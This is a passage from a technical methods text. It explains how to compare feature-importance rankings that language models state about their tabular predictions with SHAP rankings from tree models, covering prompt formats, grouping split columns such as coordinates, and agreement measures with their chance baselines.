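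The wording of the question can make this difference unclear. In their second study, AlMarri and colleagues asked what impact a feature "will have on the classification task", and allowed the answers positive, neutral and negative. A model could reasonably read this as a question about finance, whereas "which features most affected the probability you just gave?" can only be about its own prediction. When the aim is to study how the model explains itself, the question should refer to the prediction.

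It also matters whether the question comes in the same conversation as the prediction. There, the model can draw on everything already written, including the row, the example houses and its own answer. Jeong and colleagues tested many ways of asking but did not compare asking in the same conversation with asking in a new one. In principle, pasting the full transcript into a new conversation should make little difference, because the model works from the text in either case, but omitting part of it could matter a lot.

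A sensible default is to ask each follow-up question directly after the prediction, in its own copy of the conversation. In the house-price study, this would have kept the price range out of the prompt for the feature list. A second run in a new conversation, with the row and the predicted price but no example houses, would show how much the list depends on the examples.

### Lists, full orders and scores

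Jeong and colleagues compared three formats on 14 small datasets. In the first, the language model gave each feature a score from 0 to 1, with a separate prompt for each feature. In the second, it saw all the feature names and ranked them. In the third, it chose one feature at a time, and after each choice the researchers told it how well a simple model predicted with the features chosen so far. They judged each format by how well the chosen features predicted the outcome.

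GPT-4 did about equally well with all three formats, but smaller models were less consistent. On a German credit dataset, GPT-3.5's scores led to a summary accuracy of 0.716, close to the 0.697 for randomly chosen features, while its full ranking led to 0.750. These models date from 2023. The differences between formats shrank as the models got larger, so they may be even smaller for current models.

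The formats also treat correlated features differently. When a model scores features separately, a high score for grade is no reason to score sub-grade lower, so both can end up near the top. When it picks features in sequence, sub-grade adds little once grade has been picked, so the model may skip it. Jeong and colleagues similarly suggest that single scores capture a feature's importance on its own, while sequential choices capture what it adds to the features already selected. Scoring is therefore closer to conditional filling, which shares credit between correlated columns, and sequential choice is closer to a Lasso model.

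Scores are less precise than they look. When Jeong and colleagues changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–10 or 8–24, the order of the features also changed, though less so for the larger models. Asking where a score came from did not produce a reliable explanation. GPT-3.5 had scored the number of pregnancies at 0.6 as a predictor of diabetes. Its explanation added 0.2 for medical knowledge to a starting value of 0.5, then reduced the total from 0.7 to 0.6 with an invalid "normalization" step. Llama 2 70B's explanation called its score a Shapley value, but its next answer retracted this after the researchers pointed out that the model had no data.

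For tables with up to about 20 features, a full ranking is usually best, since it also provides the top five. The researcher should check that every feature appears exactly once and let the model answer "no effect" for a feature, because otherwise it has to rank features it may have ignored. With hundreds of columns, a top-five or top-ten list is more practical.

Even asking for a short justification can change a model's answers. AlMarri and colleagues asked models about the direction of 12 features in the loan data, with and without requesting a brief explanation, and compared the answers with the directions in each model's own SHAP values. Requesting the explanation raised the number of matches for Mistral-7B from three to seven but lowered it for Qwen-2.5-7B from four to three. The prompt for the main comparison should therefore stay fixed, with any variations reported separately.

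### Feature names, order and repeated answers

When Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-4 neutral names such as "feature_1" to score, the features it selected did worse than randomly selected features on 11 of the 14 datasets. This is unsurprising, because the names were the only information GPT-4 had.

When the model also sees the rows, neutral names may change its predictions as well as its explanations. AlMarri and colleagues recommend neutral names to stop words such as "cash" or "profit" from biasing the model, but did not test the idea. A run with neutral names throughout evaluates a different predictor from the one people would use. The main comparison should therefore keep the real names in both the prediction prompt and the question, and only a control should use neutral names.

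The order of the features could matter too, since a model may be biased towards names near the start of a list. AlMarri and colleagues suggest varying the order and the punctuation to see whether predictions and explanations remain stable. However, shuffling the features in the prediction prompt may change the prediction itself, so it is better to shuffle only the list of names in the question. Shuffling the prediction prompt can be a separate test.

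Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, which is meant to make them always choose the most likely next token. Jeong and colleagues therefore collected five answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for each question and averaged the scores. The same approach works for ranked lists if the model is asked about each row five times, with the names in a new order each time, and the positions are averaged. The spread of the answers is also worth reporting, because if floor area comes first in all five lists but the number of bathrooms ranges from second to ninth, a mismatch with the tree ranking over bathrooms could easily be noise.

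### Getting a ranking from free text

Some researchers let the language model explain a prediction in its own words, then extract the importance of each feature from the explanation. According to VUMC News, a team led by Congning Ni and Zhijun Yin at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this with data on 2,364 cancer patients. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict which patients would stop their at-home cancer medication earlier than planned. The model reached an F1 score of 87%, compared with 83% for the best of four conventional models. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who stopped early with the share of patients who stopped early that the model flagged.

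The team used SHAP for the conventional model. For GPT-4o, they asked for explanations of individual predictions and converted the text into importance scores with a new method called mimic-SHAP. Despite the method's name, these scores form a stated ranking, not a reliance ranking, because they come from GPT-4o's explanations.

Body mass index and age were at the top of both rankings. Further down, GPT-4o's explanations gave more weight to the patients' earlier conditions, while the conventional model gave more to drug exposures and medical procedures. The two models may have used different information, but the difference could also come from the format of the explanations, since an earlier illness is easier to fit into a written account of why a patient might stop treatment than one of many procedure codes.

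The news report does not explain how mimic-SHAP assigns its scores, and several methods are possible. For example, an explanation might read, "Her age is a concern, and her low body mass index greatly raises the risk. Her blood pressure is normal." Counting mentions gives each feature one point. Ranking by order of mention puts age first. Ranking by strength of wording puts body mass index first and blood pressure last. Vague phrases are also hard to score, because "her medical history" could refer to dozens of columns.

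Researchers who use free text should write the coding rules before seeing the tree ranking, so that they aren't tempted to interpret unclear phrases as matches. Two people, or a person and a second language model, should then independently code a sample of the explanations, and the researchers should report how often the two agree. Asking the original model for a ranked list after the free explanation also helps. If the coded text and the list disagree about which feature matters most, at least one of them is a poor record of the model's stated ranking.

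### Pooling both sides in the same way

Asking the language model about individual predictions produces one list of features per row, and the researcher has to combine hundreds of these lists into a single ranking. The usual ranking for the tree model averages absolute SHAP values across rows. If the researcher combines the language model's lists by counting how often each feature appears, the two rankings can differ even when the underlying explanations agree.

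Suppose a waterfront view has a SHAP value of 100 for a tenth of the houses and 0 for the rest, while the number of bathrooms has a SHAP value of either 8 or -8 for every house.

| | Waterfront view | Bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 10 | 8 |
| Share of top-five lists it can enter | 10% | 100% |

The view ranks higher by mean absolute SHAP. Bathrooms can rank higher by appearances if at most four other features have larger effects on any one house. Even if the language model's list for every house exactly matched the features with the tree model's five largest SHAP values, a researcher who counted appearances for the language model and averaged absolute SHAP values for the tree model would find that the two models rank the view and bathrooms differently.

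Lundberg and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a single number that mixes up an effect's size with how common it is. The guide to SHAP's beeswarm plot notes that the mean favours broad effects over rare large ones, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value as an alternative. Counting appearances favours broad effects more than the mean does, because a rare effect of 100 counts the same as a rare effect of 20 if both make the list.

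The simplest solution is to rank features by how often they appear in the top five. For each row, the researcher lists the five features with the largest absolute SHAP values in the tree model and the first five features in the language model's answer, then counts how often each feature appears in the SHAP lists and in the language model's lists. Averaging scores instead would require both methods' scores to be comparable across rows. SHAP values are comparable because they are in dollars or percentage points, but nothing ensures that a language model's score of 0.7 represents the same effect for one house as for another.

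Counting top-five appearances treats first and fifth place alike, so area and location tie if both appear in every list, even if area always comes first. Counts of first places and top-three places can separate them. In a table with 14 features, a feature ranked at random would appear in 36% of top-five lists, so a moderate count isn't evidence of importance. The mean absolute SHAP is worth reporting alongside the counts, because a feature that ranks much higher by the mean than by count probably has large effects on a few rows.

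If the language model answered a single question about the task in general, it gave only one ranking, so there are none to pool. Researchers usually compare that ranking with the one given by mean absolute SHAP, although the model's answer may reflect a different definition of importance. A researcher can make the question more specific by asking which features change predicted prices the most on average across all houses, which is close to what mean absolute SHAP measures.

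## Combining features that are split across columns

Datasets often store a house's location in several columns, although a buyer thinks of it as one thing. In the house-price study, LightGBM received latitude and longitude, while GPT-4o-mini also received a street address. Other datasets include a postcode, a district or distances to landmarks. Researchers also often split a categorical feature into one-hot columns before training a tree model. A borrower's home ownership, for example, becomes four columns named Mortgage, Own, Rent and Others, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest.

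Splitting a feature across columns distorts both rankings. SHAP divides the credit for location between latitude and longitude, so each may rank below floor area even if location as a whole matters more. A language model that names both columns uses two of its top five places on location. Combining such columns into feature groups before comparing the lists addresses this, but location can rank at the top or the bottom of the tree model's list depending on how the columns are combined.

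### Adding SHAP values within each row

Suppose a tree model gives three houses these SHAP values:

| | Latitude | Longitude | Latitude + longitude | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | +30 | −25 | +5 | +20 |
| House 2 | −20 | +25 | +5 | −26 |
| House 3 | +10 | +5 | +15 | +20 |
| Mean absolute value | 20 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 22 |

A researcher can add the two coordinates' SHAP values for each house and then average the absolute values of the sums, which gives location a score of 8.3. Adding the two columns' mean absolute values, 20 and 18.3, gives 38.3 instead. Floor area scores 22, so adding within each house ranks location last, while adding the column means ranks it first.

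The 8.3 is how far a house's location typically moves its predicted price from the average. The 38.3 is the total movement attributed to the two columns, including movements that cancel out. House 1 might be in the north of the county, where prices are generally high, but on the cheaper eastern side. Its latitude adds 30 and its longitude subtracts 25, so its location adds only 5 to its predicted price. Adding the absolute values would give 55.

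Only the sum within each house preserves the additivity of SHAP values. If the average prediction is 300, the model predicts 300 + 5 + 20 = 325 for House 1. Using 55 for location instead of 5 would give 375, which is not the model's prediction.

Adding absolute values also makes the result depend on the direction of the map's axes. Suppose a model's predicted price rises by 3 for every kilometre north and falls by 3 for every kilometre east. A house 10 km north and 10 km east of the average location gets SHAP values of +30 for north and −30 for east. If the axes instead point north-west and north-east, both values are zero, because the house is at the average on the north-west axis and the north-east axis has no effect on price. The sum is zero with either pair of axes, but the total of the absolute values falls from 60 to 0.

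The sum of the absolute values is always at least as large as the result of adding within rows, and the two are equal only if a group's columns never have SHAP values with opposite signs in the same row. Summing absolute values therefore tends to raise the scores of groups with many columns the most. A district feature with 50 one-hot columns could move up the ranking because its score adds 50 small absolute values, even if the signed values would mostly have cancelled.

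*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added up the SHAP values of one-hot columns for each loan, including the four columns for home ownership. *Geographic Components*, a guide to the R package shapviz, does the same for coordinates. It is unclear whether Geerts and colleagues also added SHAP values this way when they merged their coordinates.

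If the tree ranking counts how often each feature appears in a top five, split columns have to be merged before counting. As separate columns, latitude and longitude have the two largest effects for House 1. After merging, floor area has a larger effect than location (20 versus 5).

### Summing columns or treating them as one player

Adding the location columns' SHAP values within each row keeps the total correct, but the sum can differ from the credit location would have received as a single feature. This can happen when an effect depends on several location columns and also on another feature.

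Suppose a model adds 60 to the price of large houses in one neighbourhood, and identifying the neighbourhood requires both latitude and longitude. For simplicity, hidden features take their values from a single reference house, which is small and outside the neighbourhood's ranges of both latitude and longitude. The model then adds the 60 only when latitude, longitude and area are all revealed, so whichever is revealed last gets credit for all of it.

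With three separate columns, there are six possible orders, and each column comes last in two of them. Each column gets 20, so summing the two location columns gives location 40 and area 20. If location is treated as a single player, there are only two orders, and location and area get 30 each. The model is the same in both cases, so location's extra 10 comes from occupying two columns.

A general rule follows from splitting a prediction into parts that belong to different sets of features. The part for a set *S* is its Harsanyi dividend, *d*(*S*), named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is what remains of *v*(*S*) after subtracting the average prediction and the dividends of all smaller sets within *S*. In the earlier example of a house worth 420, the dividend was 60 for area, 40 for location and 20 for the two together. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*,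 describe SHAP in these terms. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) includes a proof that the Shapley value divides each part equally among the features in its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

If *S* includes at least one column from a group *G*, adding up the columns' SHAP values gives the group this share of *d*(*S*):

$$\frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}$$

If the group is a single player, it splits the dividend equally with the features in *S* that lie outside the group, so its share is

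$$\frac{1}{|S \setminus G| + 1}$$

| Features in the interaction | Location's share when summed | Location's share as one player |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude, longitude | 1 | 1 |
| Latitude, area | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Latitude, longitude, area | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Latitude, longitude, area, grade | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Latitude, longitude, postcode, area | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The shares are equal if the interaction stays within the group or involves only one of its columns. Otherwise, summing gives the group a larger share than treating it as a single player. Adding a column can increase the difference. In the last row, the model also needs the postcode to identify the neighbourhood, so location's summed share rises from 2/3 to 3/4, while its share as a single player stays at 1/2.

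For a comparison with a language model, it is better to define the split columns as a single player, because the number of columns reflects an arbitrary choice about how to store the data. Summing the columns' SHAP values is much easier, since standard software already computes them, so it helps to know when the two methods give similar results.

### When the sum is close enough

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula to groups of columns instead of single columns. They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its columns' Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent.

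They need independence because they use conditional filling, which shares credit between correlated features. With independent filling, the first condition is enough.

In simulations with ten features in three or five groups, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not widen the gap. This fits the rule, since each product involves only one feature from each group.

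They also report a large gap for a non-linear model with pairwise interactions between groups, even when all the features were independent. By the rule, the gap should have been zero. Sampling error is a likely cause, because they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws and the interactions included squared terms, which make such estimates noisy.

The case against summing is strongest for categorical features. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, call the practice "generally not justified and false". They built a model in which the effects of three numerical features depended on a category with three values. They compared the category's true Shapley value with the sums from one-hot encoding and from dummy encoding, which leaves out one of the columns. The choice of encoding could change whether the category appeared to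 raise or lower a prediction, and the sign of the sum often differed from that of the true value. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new rows, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot.

Amoukou and colleagues designed this example so that the category interacted with everything else, which means it doesn't show how large the error is in a typical loan model. But they also prove that treating the encoded columns as a single player gives exactly the value the original category would have had. A related proof for numerical features shows that the value of a joint location player stays the same if someone rewrites the model to take another coordinate system, such as distance and direction from the city centre.

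Treating a group of features as one player, instead of summing their separate values, can also change the values of features outside the group. In the neighbourhood example, area gets 20 when the coordinates are separate players and 30 when they are one. A researcher who wants joint values for location therefore has to recompute the values for every feature.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, reach the same conclusion for independent filling. They call adding up the Shapley values of encoded columns a "common misconception" and recommend the Owen value, which divides credit between groups first and then within each group. The Owen value uses only orders that keep each group's columns together. In the neighbourhood example, four of the six orders qualify. Area comes last in two of them and each coordinate in one, so area gets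 30 and the coordinates get 15 each. The coordinates add up to 30, the same as when location is treated as a single player, so the Owen value suits anyone who wants both the total for location and a breakdown by column.

Grouping also reduces the number of impossible rows that independent filling creates. When columns are filled separately, the software may combine one house's latitude with another's longitude and place a Seattle home in Lake Washington. It may also fill one-hot columns so that a borrower both rents and owns, or does neither. With a joint player, the software takes all the hidden values from the same background row, so the location or category is always a real one. It may still not fit the rest of the row, as when a farm-sized plot is placed downtown.

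### Methods designed for location

*GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) treats all location columns as one player and splits each prediction into four kinds of terms: the average, the effect of location, the effects of the other features, and the interaction between location and each of those features. Treating coordinates as separate features gives valid Shapley values for a game in which the columns are the players, but it doesn't give the value of location. Li's claim that it would violate the theoretical properties of Shapley values is therefore too strong.

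GeoShapley works with any model that can make predictions, because it extends Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to predictions with different features hidden. Li tested it on a simulated map of 2,500 points with known effects, and it recovered those effects exactly when applied to the true formula. Li also applied it to an XGBoost model of 16,581 house sales in King County from 2014 and 2015, the same market and period as in the study by Geerts and colleagues. The model had two coordinates and eight other features, so merging the coordinates cut the number of feature combinations from 1,024 to 512.

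Ranking features by GeoShapley's location term alone can understate location, because that term excludes interactions. For the house worth 420, GeoShapley's regression would give 60 to area, 40 to location and 20 to their interaction, whereas the Shapley value of location is 50. To get a ranking comparable with ordinary SHAP values, a researcher should split each interaction equally between location and the other feature, then take absolute values.

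The running time depends mostly on the model. In *Improving the Computational Efficiency and Explainability of GeoAggregator*, Deng, Li and Wang (2025) ran GeoShapley on a laptop with 30 background rows. The run took about 100 seconds for XGBoost and about 1,800 seconds for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Their transformer was small and built for spatial data.

Another approach is to train a tree model for which summing is exact. The shapviz guide first fits XGBoost to Miami house prices without restrictions and warns that the summed location effect may depend on features such as living area. It then adds distances to the city centre, the ocean, the railway and the highway, and lets the model combine location columns only with one another. Each tree uses either location columns or a single other feature, so the model meets the first of Jullum and colleagues'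 conditions.

This restriction changes the model and may make it less accurate. The drop in accuracy may be small if the model predicts the logarithm of the price, as it does in the guide, because effects that add up in logarithms multiply in dollars. A good neighbourhood can then still add more dollars to a large house than to a small one.

### A check on the tree ranking

A sensible procedure is to add SHAP values within each row for the full test set, then compute joint values for a sample of perhaps 100 rows. If location has the same rank both ways in that sample, adding the values is good enough. If not, the ranking should use the joint values. A table with 14 columns, two of them coordinates, has 13 players when the coordinates are grouped, which gives 8,192 subsets. With 100 background rows, each house needs about 820,000 predictions, which is manageable for a tree model. Grouping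 more columns greatly reduces the number of subsets, by a factor of more than ten trillion for 50 features in five groups.

Other importance measures avoid having to combine SHAP values. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) describes two based on prediction error. One shuffles all of a group's columns together, so that each house gets another house's complete location, and measures how much the error grows. The other removes the group and retrains the model.

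Geerts and colleagues in effect did the second when they trained LightGBM without coordinates. The error rose sharply in King County and Beijing, so location mattered to LightGBM's accuracy there, however the researchers merged the SHAP values. But this comparison can't show where location ranks, because the study did not remove the other features in turn. Retraining can also understate a group's importance if the remaining columns contain some of the same information.

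### Deciding which columns belong together

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other, and note that there is no gold standard. Grouping by meaning is better for a comparison with a language model, because the model answers with feature names. Grouping by correlation could merge floor area with the number of bathrooms, and a model that named only bathrooms would then get credit for naming floor area.

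Grouping by meaning still leaves some cases unclear. The Barcelona data, for example, contain both coordinates and distances to landmarks. If the researcher counts the distances as part of location, a language model that cites distance to the centre has cited location, and the tree model's location group also becomes more important. If the researcher treats the distances as separate features, the same answer may count as a mismatch with a tree model that relies on coordinates. In the loan data, merging grade with sub-grade would probably remove much of the apparent disagreement over grade.

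Broader groups make two lists more likely to agree. If a researcher reduces a table to five groups, for example, any two top-five lists will contain the same groups. The groups should therefore be no broader than the duplication requires. Where the choice between two groupings is debatable, the researcher should report the result for both.

### Mapping the language model's answers to groups

The language model's answers need the same groups as the tree model. The researcher should write down which names belong to which group before seeing either ranking, because a vague answer such as "size" is easy to interpret in whichever way improves the match. A mapping for a house-price table might look like this:

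| Names in the answer | Group |
|---|---|
| latitude, longitude, coordinates, address, postcode, neighbourhood | Location |
| sqft_living, living area, interior size | Floor area |
| sqft_lot, plot size | Lot size |
| size, with no further detail | Ambiguous: score both ways |
| market conditions | No matching column: keep as a miss |

A name without a matching column should stay in the list as a miss, because deleting it would reward the model for naming something that wasn't in the table.

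Requiring exact column names simplifies the mapping. Geng and colleagues did this and used no list of synonyms. In one of their tests, the language models only had to repeat a ranking from the prompt, and one of 3,000 answers contained an invalid name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "delinquencies in the past two years" to "delinquencies in the past two months". No answer contained duplicates. Features split across columns still need to be grouped, since "latitude" and "longitude" are both valid names.

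The next step after mapping is to merge duplicates. If a model answers "living area, latitude, longitude, grade, waterfront", the merged list has only four features (floor area, location, grade and waterfront). Comparing these with five from the tree model would penalise the language model for using two names for location, so the list needs a fifth feature.

The simplest way to be sure of getting *K* different groups is to ask from the start for *K* names plus one for every extra column in a group. If location appears in the prompt as latitude, longitude and an address, there are two extra columns, so a top five requires seven names. A full ranking always provides enough names if the model completes it. When Geng and colleagues asked for a ranking of all 24 loan features, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always gave one, but Gemini 2.5 Flash never did and often stopped after one or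 two names. Newer models may be more reliable, but the researcher should still check for incomplete lists.

If the answers have already been collected and contain only five names, asking again for the missing one may produce a different list. It is safer to shorten the tree model's list to match, which in the example above means comparing four features with four.

The merged group also needs a position in the list. It usually takes the position of its highest-ranked column, so location would be second in the example. This can place a group too low. If a model ranks latitude and longitude fourth and fifth, location as a whole might be the most important feature, but a list of positions can't show this.

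A new study can avoid the problem by offering the groups as options, for example "location (address, latitude and longitude)". Location then counts as one feature for the language model, as it does for the tree model when SHAP treats the group as a joint player. However, the word "location" may make the language model more likely to choose that option because of the common saying about house prices. Asking the question both ways, in separate copies of the conversation, would show how much the wording matters.

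### Equal labels and unequal inputs

Combining the columns may give both rankings a feature called location, but the two models still received different information. LightGBM receives two coordinates and can learn that houses near a certain point are expensive only from the prices in its training data. A language model that reads an address in Medina, a wealthy town on Lake Washington, may already associate the name with high prices. However, LightGBM can use its many local sales to learn price differences between neighbouring areas that no text describes.

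An address may also contain information about other features. A street name can suggest that a house is on the waterfront, and an apartment number indicates the type of building. If a language model uses the address to infer these features, the researcher's mapping still counts the address as location, while the tree model gets the same information from a separate waterfront or building-type column.

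A match on location therefore shows that both models rank the same topic highly, even though they may have different information about it. A mismatch could come from the difference in inputs as well as from the explanation. To reduce that difference, the researcher can take the postcode or district from the address and give it to the tree model as a category, grouped with the coordinates. The tree model would still have no information about the district beyond its training rows. The researcher can also remove the address from the language model's prompt, which makes the inputs more similar but tests the model with less information than a buyer would give it. If removing the address changes location's place in the stated ranking, the ranking depends on the form in which the model received the location.

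## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once both lists use the same feature groups, a researcher can score their similarity, but the result depends heavily on the measure. In the loan study by AlMarri and colleagues, LightGBM and the language model Gemma-2-9B share three of their top five features, yet the rank correlation over the ten features in the published table is zero. To interpret a score, a researcher also needs to know how closely two unrelated rankings would match, and how closely the rankings from two equally good tree models would match.

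### Comparing the top of two lists

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted different directions of effect, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. All but one said importance scores from different methods are not directly comparable, so the researchers based their measures on features' positions in the ranking and directions of effect instead.

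Four of these measures use only the *K* highest-ranked features. Write *A*<sub>*K*</sub> and *B*<sub>*K*</sub> for the sets of top *K* features in the two lists, *r*(*i*) for the position of feature *i* in a list, and *s*(*i*) for the direction of its effect, positive or negative. The first measure, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is top-K overlap:

$$\text{top-}K\text{ overlap} = \frac{|A_K \cap B_K|}{K}$$

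$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in A_K \cap B_K : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{K}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in A_K \cap B_K : s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{K}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in A_K \cap B_K : r_A(i) = r_B(i),\ s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{K}$$

Top-K overlap ignores the order within the top *K* and treats a feature in position *K* + 1 as if it were last. Rank agreement considers order but is too strict for most purposes. Suppose one list is "area, location, grade, bathrooms, age" and the other is "waterfront, area, location, grade, bathrooms". They share four of five features in the same order, but rank agreement is 0 because the extra feature at the top of the second list moves the others down one place. Sign agreement also ignores order, and signed rank agreement is at least as strict as rank agreement.

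### Comparing whole rankings

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare complete rankings. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For *M* features without ties, where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference between the two positions of feature *i*, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of features. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then

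$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

A Kendall coefficient of 0.5 means that the two rankings put 75% of feature pairs in the same order. Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank, so one feature that moves from first to last affects it more than several small swaps do.

Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. A swap between first and second place lowers either coefficient as much as a swap between 13th and 14th. In tables with many unimportant features, a high coefficient can therefore hide disagreement about the important ones. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air. Spearman's coefficient between the models' SHAP rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, mostly because the same features barely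 mattered in all six. For the top five features, the average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists) was only 0.44, which corresponds to about three shared features out of five. One pair of models had only one top-five feature in common.

Both coefficients also require the two rankings to contain the same features, which top-five lists rarely do. Geng and colleagues therefore computed Kendall's coefficient only on the features that appear in both top-K lists. This measures the order of the shared features but ignores every feature that one list lacks. If two top-five lists share only area and location, and both rank area above location, the coefficient is 1 even though three features in each list have no match. Reports should therefore always give the overlap between the lists alongside the coefficient.

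### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed rank-biased overlap to compare incomplete lists that share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. It compares the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and takes a weighted average of the overlaps. If *X*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of items that the two lists share in their first *d* positions, then

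$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{X_d}{d}$$

The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. One can interpret it as the probability that a reader going down the lists continues after each position. This reader looks at 1/(1 − *p*) positions on average, which is five for *p* = 0.8 and ten for *p* = 0.9.

If the lists stop after five features, the remaining terms of the sum are unknown. With *p* = 0.8, those terms carry 33% of the weight. Researchers can calculate a lower bound by assuming no further matches and an upper bound by assuming as many as possible. They usually report a value in between, calculated by assuming that the overlap at the last seen position continues.

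Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top and works with lists that contain different features, so it suits top-five and top-ten lists. Its main weakness here is that it was designed for lists with no fixed end. A table has a fixed set of features, so two full rankings must eventually contain the same ones, and the score can't fall to 0. If the overlap counts as complete after the last feature, two random rankings of *M* features score on average

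$$\frac{1-p^M}{M(1-p)}$$

For 14 features, the score expected by chance is 0.34 with *p* = 0.8 and 0.55 with *p* = 0.9. A score of 0.55 could therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on the *p* that the researcher chose.

Ties need care with every measure, because a language model that scores features from 0 to 1 may give several of them 0.8. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that using the same arbitrary rule to break ties in both lists, such as alphabetical order, inflates the score, because tied items then appear in the same order in both. They propose several corrections. The one for comparisons with a reference ranking averages over all possible ways to break the ties, which suits a comparison with a tree ranking. For Spearman's coefficient, tied features usually share the average of their positions, and the coefficient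 is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's coefficient has a corrected version, *τ*<sub>b</sub>, which replaces the denominator with

$$\sqrt{(P - T_A)(P - T_B)}$$

where *P* is the total number of pairs and *T*<sub>*A*</sub> and *T*<sub>*B*</sub> are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

### What chance alone produces

If someone draws two top-K lists at random from *M* features, they share *K*²/*M* features on average. The probability that they share exactly *x* is

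$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{M-K}{K-x}}{\binom{M}{K}}$$

For lists of five, this gives very different baselines for the four housing markets that Geerts and colleagues studied:

| Number of features | Average shared | Chance of three or more | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (King County) | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.023 |
| 16 (Flanders) | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 17 (Beijing) | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
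| 35 (Barcelona) | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |

Three matches out of five would be unremarkable in King County, where one in five random pairs of lists has at least three matches, but less so in Barcelona, where only about one in 70 does.

Merging columns reduces the number of features and therefore raises the baseline. If King County's 14 variables include two coordinates and a researcher merges them into location, 13 features remain and the chance of three or more matches rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the researcher merges Barcelona's 35 variables into eight broad groups, the chance rises from 0.014 to 0.82. The baseline should therefore use the number of groups, not the number of columns.

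When a dataset has few features, two explanations can overlap heavily by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists on a dataset with only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Random lists would have an average overlap of 0.71. They also found lower rank agreement on a credit dataset with 20 features, and suggest that the larger number of features may be the reason. Rank agreement would also be lower by chance, because its expected value for random rankings of *M* features is 1/*M*, or 0.14 for seven features and 0.05 for 20.

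Overlap also rises with *K*. Geng and colleagues asked language models to guess how XGBoost had ranked 24 features for each of 500 loans. The overlaps rise steadily down the table, but so does chance:

| *K* | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chance (*K*/24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

GPT-4-turbo's overlap of 0.82 at *K* = 20 is slightly worse than chance. The researchers note that larger values of *K* naturally give higher overlaps and that smaller values are more informative.

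The 95% interval around that 0.82 is 0.818 to 0.824, which excludes the chance level of 0.833. But the 500 loans are not 500 independent tests, so this doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo is reliably worse than chance. A language model may give nearly the same ranking for every loan, in which case one unlucky ranking is counted 500 times. The same problem can make a model look reliably better than chance.

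A permutation test accounts for repetition in the language model's answers. The researcher randomly swaps the feature names in the model's lists, using the same swaps for every row, and recomputes the average overlap. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much overlap to expect from equally repetitive lists if their features were chosen at random.

For Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, chance gives an average of 0, but single values vary widely in small tables. The standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient between random rankings is

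$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

This is 0.28 for 14 features and 0.17 for 35.

### A stronger baseline and a ceiling

A language model can easily beat chance, because anyone who knows a little about houses would rank floor area above the month number. For a stronger baseline, the researcher gives the same model the task description and feature names, without any rows or predictions, and asks for a ranking in the same format. The researcher then compares this ranking with the tree ranking, using the same score as for the stated ranking.

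Jeong and colleagues show that a baseline ranking based on feature names alone can be hard to beat. They compared language models' names-only importance scores with the mean absolute SHAP values of XGBoost models. Kendall's coefficient generally rose with the size of the language model, but the scores didn't consistently match SHAP better than they matched other measures of importance, such as simple correlation with the outcome. If the ranking a language model states after a prediction agrees with the SHAP ranking no better than its names-only ranking does, general knowledge is enough to explain the agreement.

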